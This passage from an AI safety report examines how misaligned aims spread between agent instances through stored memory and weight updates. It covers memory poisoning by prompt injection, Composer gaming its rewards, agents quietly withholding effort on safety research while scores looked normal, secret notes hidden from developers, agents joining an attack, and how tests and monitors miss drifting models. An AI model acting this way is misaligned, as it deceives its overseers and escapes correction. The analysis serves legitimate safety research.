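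Repeating tasks would be the easiest way to learn more. A 46% success rate could mean that agents have a 46% chance on every task, or that they always solve 46% of the tasks and never solve the others. With three independent attempts at each task, agents would solve about 84% of tasks at least once in the first case, but still only 46% in the second. A laboratory can fix a reliability problem by running more instances if it can recognise a correct result, but more attempts won't give the model a skill it lacks.

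Researchers could isolate the effect of memory by giving agents the same week-long projects under three conditions: with no notes, with the agent's own notes, and with a full briefing from someone who knows the project. If the briefing helped much more than the agent's notes, it would be worth improving the agent's written memory. If agents still failed with the briefing, the earlier comparison between a frozen model and one that learns could show whether the judgement they lack has to be in the weights. Even if it does, periodic retraining might be enough, so the experiment would also have to test whether learning during the project works better than waiting for the next model.

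These experiments would be difficult to run in time. According to Axios, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer capture improvements in its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is having similar trouble. A good test of judgement would have to follow research choices until their results were known, which can take months, and by then the laboratory would probably have replaced the model.

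## How goals and planted instructions spread through stored memory

A harmful aim that appears in one session usually disappears with that session's text. If the agent writes the aim down where other instances will read it, those instances can adopt it even though the model's weights stay the same. Most of the earlier pathways can at least begin without memory, but this one needs a channel between sessions from the start. The aim may arise in the agent itself, or an outsider may plant it.

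### From one instance to others

Alex Mallen describes the first possibility in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An unusual situation, perhaps too rare to appear in the developer's tests, brings out a harmful aim in one instance. That instance records the aim where others will read it, and they adopt it and may record it again. Mallen calls this memetic spread because the aim passes between instances much as ideas pass between people. An agent that behaved well in every test before release could then behave badly in many of its sessions.

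In Mallen's example, an AI system dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions this leads only to a trivial, harmless change. But occasionally the system leaves a note encouraging later instances to do more for AI welfare, and it keeps the note secret because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over many sessions, the concern could grow into an aim strong enough to motivate taking power over the developer. Mallen adds that the original concern might be justified.

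Goals and instructions can also spread by accident. An agent may continue a pattern it finds in a shared codebase. Mythos Preview sometimes did this when Anthropic's outside partner placed it partway through a sabotaged project.

Whether an aim spreads or dies out depends on how many sessions read each note and how many of those pass it on. If r later sessions read a note, and a share q of them adopt the aim and write it down again, each instance with the aim produces on average

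R = r × q

others. The aim tends to die out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of q. The researchers built 20 scenarios in which a first agent had a harmful goal in its instructions and a later agent could read its memory. The goal passed to the later agent in 58% of runs when the instructions stated it explicitly, and in 18% when they only described values, without telling the agent to act on them or pass them on. Some spread occurred with every model tested, and it stopped when the researchers removed the goal from the first agent's instructions.

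The experiment does not establish whether agents that take up the goal pass it on at the same rate. If they did, a note would need at least six readers for the goal to spread at the 18% rate, and at least two at the 58% rate. If each note had only one reader, the goal would survive three handovers 0.6% of the time at the lower rate and 20% of the time at the higher one. A project's notes file can have far more than six readers, because the scaffold may load it into every session until someone edits it.

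The experiment covers only the second and third steps. The researchers supplied the harmful goal, so the results don't show how often an ordinary agent would develop one. Checking the memory or removing the memory tool reduced how often the goal spread but did not stop it entirely.

### Why ambitious aims might spread best

Mallen is concerned mainly because some aims give an agent a motive to pass them on. An agent that only wants to finish today's task gains nothing by influencing next week's sessions, but one with a long-term aim that requires influence over the world benefits when other instances share that aim, because they can work towards it too. Such aims might therefore become common in memory even if they seldom arise, and many of them are dangerous.

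Such spread could happen before models are capable of deceptive alignment, the more familiar danger in which a model has harmful aims by the end of training and hides them during tests. To hide them, the model would have to recognise tests reliably and behave well in all of them. In Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen points out that spread after release doesn't require this ability, because the aim may not appear in any test. He considers such spread the most plausible way for a model in the near future to start working consistently against its developer, although he thinks it quite unlikely with current models.

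Anderson makes a similar argument about groups in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. If a company keeps breaking up groups of misbehaving agents, the groups with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

An agent that tries to spread an aim may still fail. A note that urges other agents to seek power is conspicuous, and an agent without that aim may ignore or report it. A bad habit that looks like ordinary project advice could spread further, even though no agent is trying to spread it. Anderson concedes that an attempt to spread an ambitious goal may be no more likely to succeed than an attempt to spread a modest one. The 18% result gives Mallen some support, since agents passed on values without being told to.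 A direct test would compare the spread of long-term aims with that of equally unusual but harmless preferences, such as a fondness for a particular file format.

### Anthropic's argument that somebody would notice

Anthropic argues in its February and April reports that a harmful aim would have trouble spreading unnoticed. For instance, a Claude Code session might come across something that triggers misalignment and then try to influence other sessions. In February, Anthropic reasoned, as it did about a shared plan for escape, that the aim would have to spread through readable text, and that if it reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice in time to stop it. The first attempt might also fail, or cause erratic behaviour that gave it away.

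An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the chance that someone notices each case. Suppose an aim reaches 300 sessions, and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting a person. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^300,

or about 95%. If the chance per session is only 0.1%, the total falls to 26%. It could be lower still if everyone relies on the same summary or the same monitor, because whatever one person misses the others will probably miss too.

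The argument is also strongest for large pieces of information, such as a detailed plan for several instances. A single sentence that changes how later agents approach their work would be easier to overlook, especially if it resembled the other advice in a notes file.

In April, Anthropic argued more cautiously that the limits on spread reduce the risk from attacks that take days and from damage that people can repair. It dropped its earlier claims that a single session was very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe and that most routes to catastrophe take days. It also acknowledged that agents might write text that monitors can't interpret, or find channels that nobody monitors. It considered this remaining risk low, partly because Mythos Preview did not seem to encode its reasoning and recent models often struggle to invent complex ciphers.

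According to the April report, an automated system reads most of the agents' work in the company's common coding tools, filters out probable false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who review around 50 transcripts a week. Whether a person notices a strange note therefore depends mostly on this filtering and on what employees happen to see in their ordinary work.

### Mallen's reply

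Mallen thinks the April report handles the threat reasonably well, and better than other companies' reports do. Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta did not discuss the threat in the documents he examined. His main criticism is that Anthropic's overall assessment does not use the report's own analysis of the threat. The April text supports this criticism. Its overall judgement of alignment covers whether Mythos Preview has dangerous tendencies and whether tests would have revealed them, but not whether a rare tendency could become common after release.

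Anthropic's reassurance rests largely on Mythos Preview being too poor at careful, long-term planning to spread an aim unnoticed. Mallen's other objection is that this will probably stop being true soon, though he mostly agrees that it is true now. Anthropic would then need another argument, and he doubts that the simplest ones would be enough.

One argument against expecting this spread is that nothing like it has happened in earlier releases. Mallen accepts that a clean record is some evidence if the next model and its uses are similar to the last. But he expects better planning, reliability and stealth to make the spread possible, so the record is least informative about models with those improvements, which matter most. Another argument is that instances don't plan when to start, so their attempts would not be concentrated at moments when nobody is watching. Mallen replies that a harmful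 aim might lead to action only when there is a good opportunity, which would have much the same effect as planning.

He proposes that Anthropic treat spread between instances as a separate risk pathway and assess whether a model's aims stay stable throughout its use. The August report lists eight pathways, none devoted to spread. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of that report's reasoning, Anthropic expects safeguards to work because a misaligned model would act several times, many of those acts would happen where monitors are looking, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. Spread could make the first two steps more likely, because more instances would misbehave. But it makes the last step harder, because stopping the instance that was caught does not remove the aim from memory. Staff would also have to find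 every note that carries it.

### The notebook nobody read for three days

The August report also describes how reluctance spread between agents at Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives a detailed account. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless but would make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their results to an automatic scoring system. Researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly.

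One agent became uncomfortable with the task. It recognised the work as legitimate safety research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found that several agents had partly refused the task.

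This is the clearest example so far of an attitude apparently spreading from one instance to others through written memory. It began in ordinary use, without a researcher supplying the aim. The explanation was in plain language, yet the people running the project took three days to notice it. This weakens the assumption that people will quickly notice whatever agents write in readable text. Anthropic's argument concerns hundreds of instances and a large piece of information, whereas this case involved several agents and a short decision, so it is not a direct counterexample.

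The other agents might have reached the same decision without the note, because they came from the same model and had the same task. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting a programming project at the same time chose the same name for their code branch. Rerunning the notebook experiment with only the note deleted would separate its influence from the agents' shared tendencies.

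The attitude that spread was also mild and arguably good, but a worse one could have spread in the same way. thezvi asks whether Anthropic would want Claude to invent new ways of corrupting models without hesitation, and he sees the incident as more a process failure, and perhaps a failure of trust, than an alignment failure. He agrees that agents should not quietly do less than they were asked, and says that Claude needs the freedom to refuse openly. Anthropic's concern is that the agents withheld effort on safety research and that the automatic scores did not show it.

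### Message boards and "MechaHitler"

The message boards behind the break-in at Hugging Face gave agents passwords and tools, and may also have influenced what the agents were willing to do. According to Anderson, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it, and some agents called themselves a "swarm". OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others.

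It is unclear how much the boards changed the agents' aims. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find a board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers may have only given it an excuse for something it was inclined to do anyway. That could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the tests and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is a poor guide to normal use. The agents also never developed a larger goal as a group than getting the answers to their exercises.

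Agents can use public websites in a similar way. According to Anderson, AISI found that instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. In April, Anthropic had considered the risk from such outside channels low because few people had access to the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's behaviour shows that these channels can matter even during testing. But the instances had similar assignments, so this is evidence that agents coordinated, not that one agent gave another a new aim.

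Mallen's example of spread in a public product is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. He interprets this as an odd character trait that spread through the internet while the model was in use. A chatbot that reads public posts can come across its own earlier statements and people's reactions to them, so those posts can work like shared memory even if nobody designed them to.

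The Grok episode shows that a company can release a chatbot and soon find it repeating an alarming persona to the public. It is weaker evidence of spread between instances, because Grok's instructions, or users who kept bringing up the persona's name, could also have encouraged the behaviour. The persona was obvious and involved no hidden long-term plan, so the episode is also weak evidence on whether an aim could spread quietly.

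### Experiments with groups of agents

The experiments in Anthropic's study of groups test how easily agents influence one another, though not through stored memory. In one, an agent made decisions from the reports of four others, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If agents judge notes from earlier sessions in a similar way, false notes might mislead older models more easily than better ones.

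Another experiment gave each member of a group of four some facts that the others lacked, while the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. In the groups, an agent with unusual information often failed to change the others' minds. This could stop a strange aim from spreading early on, but it could also prevent an agent from correcting a bad idea that had become the consensus in shared notes.

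Agents don't always adopt their peers' goals. When Anthropic told three instances of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, they began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. A conflicting assignment from a user can therefore make an agent much less likely to adopt another agent's goal. It would offer less protection against a goal that seemed to help with the assigned task.

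Researchers disagree about how easy it would be to prevent this spread. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found the risks easy to mitigate for now. He suggests this may be partly because the ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to imitate. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied agents that influence each other through subtle associations in text instead of stated aims, which Anderson thinks would be much harder to filter or monitor.

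### Instructions planted by an outsider

An attacker can skip the first of Mallen's steps by supplying the harmful aim. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as the user's. Without stored memory, the effect on the agent normally ends with the session. If the instruction gets into a memory file, it can influence later sessions in which the agent never reads the original material. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

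In July 2026 researchers tested how planted instructions spread through the memory files of Claude Code and Codex. They used an artificial workspace and two models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest being Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Untrusted material from outside rarely made the agents overwrite their memory files, but instructions already in those files could affect both the current session and later ones. How often these instructions worked and how long they lasted varied considerably with the agent, model, attacker's goal and sequence of sessions.

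These agents evidently had some defence against outside text but less against text in their own memory. This is understandable, because memory files are meant to influence later work, and an agent that treated all its notes as untrusted would get little benefit from them. A person who already has access to the files, such as a malicious colleague, is therefore a greater danger than a stranger with a web page. The risk from strangers could still matter with heavy use. If agents stored hostile text in one of every 10,000 sessions where they encountered it (an invented rate), a million such sessions would produce about 100 poisoned memories, and each could last until somebody removed it.

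An attacker might also write better instructions than an agent would think of by itself. Anthropic makes this point about poisoned training data, where a competent person could include details about how agents should coordinate. Anthropic adds that a model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen, so a detailed plan might help less than expected. Both points also apply to a poisoned notes file.

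The possible damage depends on what the agent can access and how many others read its memory. A planted instruction might expose private data or corrupt some code in one person's project, but it could do far more damage in a store shared by thousands of agents with access to important systems. According to Anderson, research on self-replicating prompt injections goes back to at least 2024. The personality files described earlier are an extreme case because they contain the agent's whole character, and an agent could copy them to new servers.

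### Is this a catastrophic pathway yet?

Spread through memory is better understood as a factor that worsens other threats than as a separate kind of catastrophe. It could make a rare fault common enough to matter for sabotage, cyberattacks or an unauthorised deployment. Suppose a harmful aim arises spontaneously in one session out of 100,000, and the agent leaves a note that 1,000 other sessions read. If 18% of those sessions adopted the aim, 181 sessions would have it instead of one. Sabotage that requires many instances to work together would become much more plausible, but also easier to detect.

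By the removal test, an aim that spreads through notes or a shared database needs cross-session memory, and written memory is enough. Removing the agents' notes would not always stop the spread, because shared code and public posts would remain in the outside world. Behaviour could therefore still spread after a company turned off its memory features.

The evidence does not yet show a complete catastrophic pathway, in which a dangerous long-term aim arises in ordinary use, spreads to many instances, and leads to a serious attempt to act on it. In the notebook case, an attitude arose naturally and apparently spread, but it was mild. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, the goals were harmful, but researchers had supplied them. The Hugging Face incident caused real damage, but the agents had a narrow aim and weakened safeguards. Mallen's judgement that the full sequence is quite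 unlikely with current models seems reasonable, but it is less certain for planted instructions, because an attacker can choose both the aim and the target.

Better planning would increase the danger, and so would memory that people can't read. Mallen expects companies to give agents more long-term memory because it is useful, and some of it may be stored as numerical data instead of text. Developers could not easily reproduce the problem in advance, since a test can't include every change that months of real use would make to the memory. Anthropic's argument that somebody would notice also depends on people being able to read the memory. The notebook went unread for three days, but the researcher who opened it found the explanation in plain English.

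## How learning in the weights could change a model's goals

People at Anthropic could read their agents' shared notebook, and deleting a few lines would have kept the agents' reluctance out of later sessions. When an update changes a model's weights, a developer can't simply look up what the model learned. The developer can watch how the model behaves and can sometimes find internal patterns associated with bad behaviour.

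A change in the weights is also harder to undo. The developer can restore an earlier version of the model, but this discards everything useful the model has learned since. An update to the weights affects every session that uses them, whereas a note affects only the sessions that load it, and sessions without the note still run the model the developer tested. A long series of updates could produce a model quite unlike the tested one. An agent's goals could change in this way through the rewards it receives for its work or through its own reflection on what it is trying to do.

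### When the job becomes the training

Before release, a developer chooses the tasks a model trains on and can leave out those that reward bad behaviour. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, points out that an agent that learns on the job could do most of its training on tasks that nobody selected with safety in mind. The reward would be whatever the job measures, such as sales, time spent on a website or tasks marked as finished.

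In an example with invented numbers, a sales agent exaggerates in 1% of its pitches. Honest pitches succeed 10% of the time and exaggerated ones 12%. If each update makes both kinds of pitch more or less common in proportion to their success, the odds of exaggeration grow by a factor of 1.2 each time. After n updates, the odds are

(1/99) × 1.2^n,

and exaggeration becomes the more common approach at the 26th update. With one update every five hours, the pace Cursor has reached with Composer, that would take less than six days. Now suppose that 5% of exaggerated pitches lead to a complaint, and that the company counts each complaint as a lost sale. The net success rate of exaggeration falls to 7%, and the habit dies out. Real training is much noisier than this, but it has the same weakness: a harm that nobody reports doesn't affect the reward.

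Jackson and colleagues describe two real cases in which Composer learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply without intervention, but Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards.

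Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because users who want to get something done will object. Each attempt to cheat then works like a bug report. Their argument is good when cheating produces broken code, which users soon notice, but weaker when it produces flattery or a misleading sales pitch, which a user may enjoy or never discover. The two exploits are narrow habits, and nothing suggests that Composer acquired a broader aim from them.

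In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent running on a model with 4 billion weights could learn from its users. Another model played the users, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used the agent for school mathematics. The student wanted homework that did not look as if an AI had written it, and asked for revisions whenever an answer contained signs such as bold text or numbered lists. A judge model scored the agent's replies from the users' reactions and turned some complaints into hints about what the agent should have done. The system updated the weights after every 16 samples. Users never mentioned their preferences in their opening messages, and Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to suit the user in three consecutive sessions.

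| Method | Average sessions, one model for all three users | Average sessions, one model per user | Student only, one model per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 10.3 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0 (written memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| Cognee (written memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 | 15.6 |

When the users shared a model, the agent adapted clearly faster through weight updates than through written memory. When each user had a separate model, the two methods were almost equal on average. Weight updates were still faster for the teaching assistant and the teacher, but the agent picked up the student's questionable preference sooner with written memory. A job can therefore teach an agent bad habits through its notes as well, but a person could find such a habit in the notes and delete it. In the shared model, the student's wish for concealment helped shape the same weights that the teacher relied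 on. The experiment measured how quickly the agent adapted, not whether it also became less honest in other work.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A habit that a model learned at work would matter much more if it changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that after they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026), the retrained model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

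Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to exploit its rewards. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging code for safety research. This resembles learning on the job more closely than the insecure-code experiment does, because the model found the exploits itself instead of copying bad examples. Composer's exploits were broadly similar, though Cursor's post reports no wider misbehaviour.

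Even training data that looks harmless can have bad effects. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, although the output has no visible connection to the trait. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers from a model that has that preference, if both started from the same original model. Agents that train on one another's work would often share an original model, and a filter for objectionable text would not flag the numbers.

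Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow harmful training spread to other requests. On one account, the training strengthens a general "evil persona" inside the model, which then appears everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends on how close a new request is to the training data. They measured this closeness for 822 prompts, using the original model's internal activity before any harmful training, and found that the retrained model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Each of the 12 correlations comes from the model layer where the relationship was strongest, which somewhat overstates the result, but the pattern held across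 many layers.

When an agent learns at work, a little bad training in one job could affect everything it does if the persona account is right. If Li and colleagues are right, most of the damage would stay close to that job, and a developer might be able to predict where it would appear. They also found that changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut broad misbehaviour by an average of 52.5%. This suggests that the risk varies by job, and that a bad habit might spread further in an agent that gives people advice than in one that writes code.

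Li and colleagues also tried to remove the misbehaviour by finding the internal pattern behind it and suppressing it. This helped when the pattern came from the same model. But when they took a pattern from a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in one trained on bad medical advice, misbehaviour increased. So there may be no single "bad values" pattern that a developer can look for after every update.

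### How far the experiments resemble real use

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a model on a concentrated set of bad examples. A real job would usually involve mostly honest work, with only some tasks that reward a shortcut, which should weaken the effect. But a deployed agent might keep learning for months from data nobody had selected, and could seek out more of the situations in which it had been rewarded before.

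The harmless data in the mixture may not prevent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common remedies, including mixing harmful data with a larger amount of harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. Models treated this way could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a request contained cues from the original training. If an agent learned a bad habit at work, the cues would come from the workplace, so it might behave well in general tests and badly in the job where it has the most access. This would be context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic already finds difficult to rule out in models with fixed weights.

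Whether the user asked for the harmful output also seems to affect what a model learns from producing it. A referee summarising Betley and colleagues' paper in its *Peer Review File* notes that the broad effect disappeared when users in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code. By analogy, an agent openly instructed to write one-sided advertising might misbehave less in other tasks than one that discovers for itself that misleading customers is profitable. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents that learn from real jobs.

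Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that many narrow bad examples in the context window can also produce broad misbehaviour, without any change to the weights. The effect ends with the session unless the scaffold supplies the examples again. If the scaffold loads a long record of bad work into each new session, that record could have some of the same influence as retraining.

### Reflection and simpler values

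The second way for goals to change starts with the agent's own reasoning. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes the process of that name, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The standard human example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions, such as that lying and cruelty are wrong, and becomes a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. The new value explains many of the old ones and resolves conflicts between them, but it may also require actions the person would once have rejected.

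An AI system could do the same with a mixture of values from its training. Ngo suggests that curiosity, a liking for more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could merge into a desire for power over the world. Obedience and ordinary morality could instead merge into a goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. The process can therefore improve or ruin an agent's values, and it is hard to predict which.

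Ngo thinks the result depends on a balance between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. He gives several reasons why AI systems might change less than people do. Large neural networks have more capacity than brains, so they may be under less pressure to simplify. Training changes a network gradually, and developers have a practical reason to want models with stable values. Even people seldom try to systematise their taste in food. Training can also make values narrower. For example, an agent that wants resources in general, but works only where money is available, may end up wanting only money.

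Such reflection could end up in the weights in two ways. An agent might reason about a conflict between its aims, and later training on that reasoning could turn the conclusion into a habit. Or the agent might reason in a particular way so that training preserves the conclusion. The second route is a form of gradient hacking, and it requires the agent to understand its own training and deliberately influence it.

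An agent can reflect without any change to its weights and write its conclusion in a file, as one did in the notebook at Anthropic. If the conclusion were stored in the weights instead, it would persist without a readable record, and the agent could act on it without repeating the reasoning that led to it.

### Would reflection change much?

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd expects capable agents to question their highest aims. An agent on a long project regularly has to ask why it is doing something. It might be sorting product reviews to compare products, and comparing products because a user asked. Herd doubts that an agent trained to reason carefully will always stop there. It may go on to ask why it follows users' requests at all, and its training provides no clear answer.

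Subramani and colleagues name several likely triggers: conflicting aims, unfamiliar situations, a developer's request to reflect, and discoveries that change how the agent understands the world. The last could happen if an agent that cares about "people" had to decide whether a new kind of digital mind counts as a person.

*Perspectives on Continual Learning*, the series' survey of AI safety researchers, found disagreement mainly about whether an agent's reflection on its goals would change them. Eight of nine respondents expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents, meaning the first able to do most of the work in the economy. The survey's organisers call it "fairly low-effort", and the respondents had read an earlier draft of the series, so the results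 show little more than that informed people disagree.

An agent's goals may drift little, partly because it will judge any proposed change by the values it already has. An honest agent, for example, has reason to reject a clever argument for lying because it values honesty. An agent may also reflect mostly on strategy, since it can look for a better way to do a task without asking whether the task is worthwhile. Training on long tasks also discourages changing goals, because an agent that abandons its assignment fails. One respondent thought that reflection was most likely when existing goals don't determine what to do in a new situation, and less likely in an agent with a single clear goal.

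Herd replies that training of this kind applies only as much pressure as the training tasks require. Once a model stops changing its aims in training, it gets no further correction, so a stronger temptation after release could overcome what it has learned. He also doubts the comparison with decent people who stay decent as they grow up, because human brains have lasting mechanisms for empathy and social approval, while language models may have only habits that resemble them. A single change of mind could persist if the model had even a little lasting memory.

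Both sides have plausible arguments but almost no direct evidence. As of September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment on the question. The closest work, by Lucassen and colleagues (2024), tested whether models moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the larger goal it served, but not whether they questioned the largest goal. Subramani and colleagues propose training models to have different goals in different situations. Researchers could then activate the goals together and see how the model resolves the conflict. Repeating this experiment with notes, with weight updates and with no memory would also show what each kind of memory contributes. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to expect some reflection but to remain unsure whether it would change much.

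### Keeping the changes within limits

Continued character training, which reinforces the personality and values the developer intended, could counteract bad lessons from the job. A company that updates its model daily could add a little of this training each time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small amount of good data reversed emergent misalignment, and it examines the effects of repeatedly pushing a model into misalignment and back. If models move easily in both directions, correcting them takes little training, but the next week's work could undo the correction. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that training may only hide the behaviour while appearing to work, which would be a more serious problem. The character training would therefore have to include situations from the job, not just friendly conversation.

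A second remedy is to limit how much the model can change. Wang and colleagues cap the influence of extreme values in each update, mainly to keep training stable, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. At one update every five hours, a model would change about 1,750 times a year. If a developer compared each version only with the one before, and accepted any fall of up to 0.05 percentage points on an honesty test, the score could fall by almost 88 points in a year and still pass every check. The developer therefore has to compare each version with the one it originally tested. A stricter design would run the two models side by side and return control to the tested one whenever their outputs differed too much, though this could be expensive, and a small difference in wording can matter more than a large one.

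Subramani and colleagues prefer to keep the most safety-critical lessons in text. In prompt optimisation, for example, a second model examines which answers earned rewards and rewrites the agent's instructions without changing its weights. People can read the new instructions and reject a line that tells the agent to mislead customers. The method doesn't yet match ordinary reinforcement learning, and a single set of instructions probably can't hold everything a skilled worker knows. If Byrnes is right about the hardest scientific work, the agents doing it will need to learn by changing their weights, which is the hardest kind of learning to inspect.

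### Which threats would gain a motive

Changed goals would matter most for threats that depend on what the model itself wants.

| Threat | Main source of motive today | What changed goals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The person seeking help | Little, though training could weaken refusals |
| Cyberattacks | Human attackers, or an agent's wish to finish a task | A stronger habit of breaking rules to finish |
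| Autonomous replication | Mostly the current task | A lasting reason to keep running |
| Sabotage of AI research | No established hidden aim | An aim shared by every session that uses the weights |
| Runaway automation | Competition and the value of faster research | Nothing needed to start it, but more danger from the resulting models |

Learning in the weights would probably increase the risk of sabotage the most. Companies may well reserve their least restricted learning agents for internal research, which has the hardest problems and gives a model the best opportunity to influence its successors. An aim learned in shared weights could also reach thousands of sessions in one update, without sessions having to read it in a note and pass it on.

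A lasting aim would change replication in a similar way, because it would give an escaped copy a reason to continue after finishing its assignment. The aim would not give the copy money, computing power or skill at avoiding defenders, so the copy could still fail for lack of them.

People who want to build weapons or rob companies already have a motive, so the danger is that they could teach an agent to cooperate. Everyone who answered the survey question about this expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to retrain a model for harmful purposes. A patient user might do this one conversation at a time, and if many people shared the weights, the retraining would also affect the model the others use.

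Learning on the job and reflection could also reinforce each other. Subramani and colleagues describe how an agent could pick up a bad aim in one kind of work, turn it into a broader goal by reflecting on it, and pass it to other instances. Experiments support parts of the first step, and the third has happened with text, but nobody has shown the whole sequence. The first step doesn't require a model that changes its own weights as it works. Composer learned its two exploits through ordinary retraining on recent use, which any developer with enough users could already do.

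## Safety measures that assume a model does not change

Memory can increase a threat that doesn't depend on it by weakening the safeguards against that threat. For example, a model that forgets everything between sessions can still help with known biological weapons, and developers limit this risk with tests, filters and training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these measures stop 95% of harmful requests. If a model that learns from its users slowly becomes more compliant, and the measures then stop only 90%, twice as many requests get through, even though the people seeking weapons are no more skilled or determined than before.

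Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* says that many methods for testing and aligning AI systems assume a single, static base model. Pre-release tests, the removal of hazardous material from training data, and most rules about which models need scrutiny depend on this assumption.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release is useful only if the model people later use is much the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as it works. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over the next six months, it picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less often. The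 original test results then no longer describe how it behaves. Constant retesting could also teach the model how to pass the tests.

Written memory causes a milder version of this problem, because the weights stay as the developer tested them but the text that guides the agent keeps changing. This can change the agent's abilities as well as its behaviour. Qin and colleagues found that memory helped agents reach good solutions sooner, so a short test of a new agent can underestimate one that has built up memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that monitors can also go out of date. A monitor tuned to the released version may flag things the system has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure.

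Developers could try to simulate months of use in advance, but they seldom have much time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and the long, networked runs that concerned Anthropic were hard to test in that time. Simulated users can talk faster than real ones, but they have to react realistically, because the model's answers affect what a real user asks next.

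A model can also accumulate too many different histories for a developer to test them all. If 0.3% of histories led to a dangerous change, a developer who simulated 1,000 histories would still have about a 5% chance of finding no such change, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million agents with separate memories would change dangerously. The calculation assumes that the simulated histories resemble real ones, but an attacker would deliberately choose an unusual one.

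Tests of unchanging models are already hard to interpret. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The benchmarks cover different risks, so some disagreement is natural, but a developer can't assume that a model that does well on one will do well on the others.

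### Experiments in which safety changed with memory

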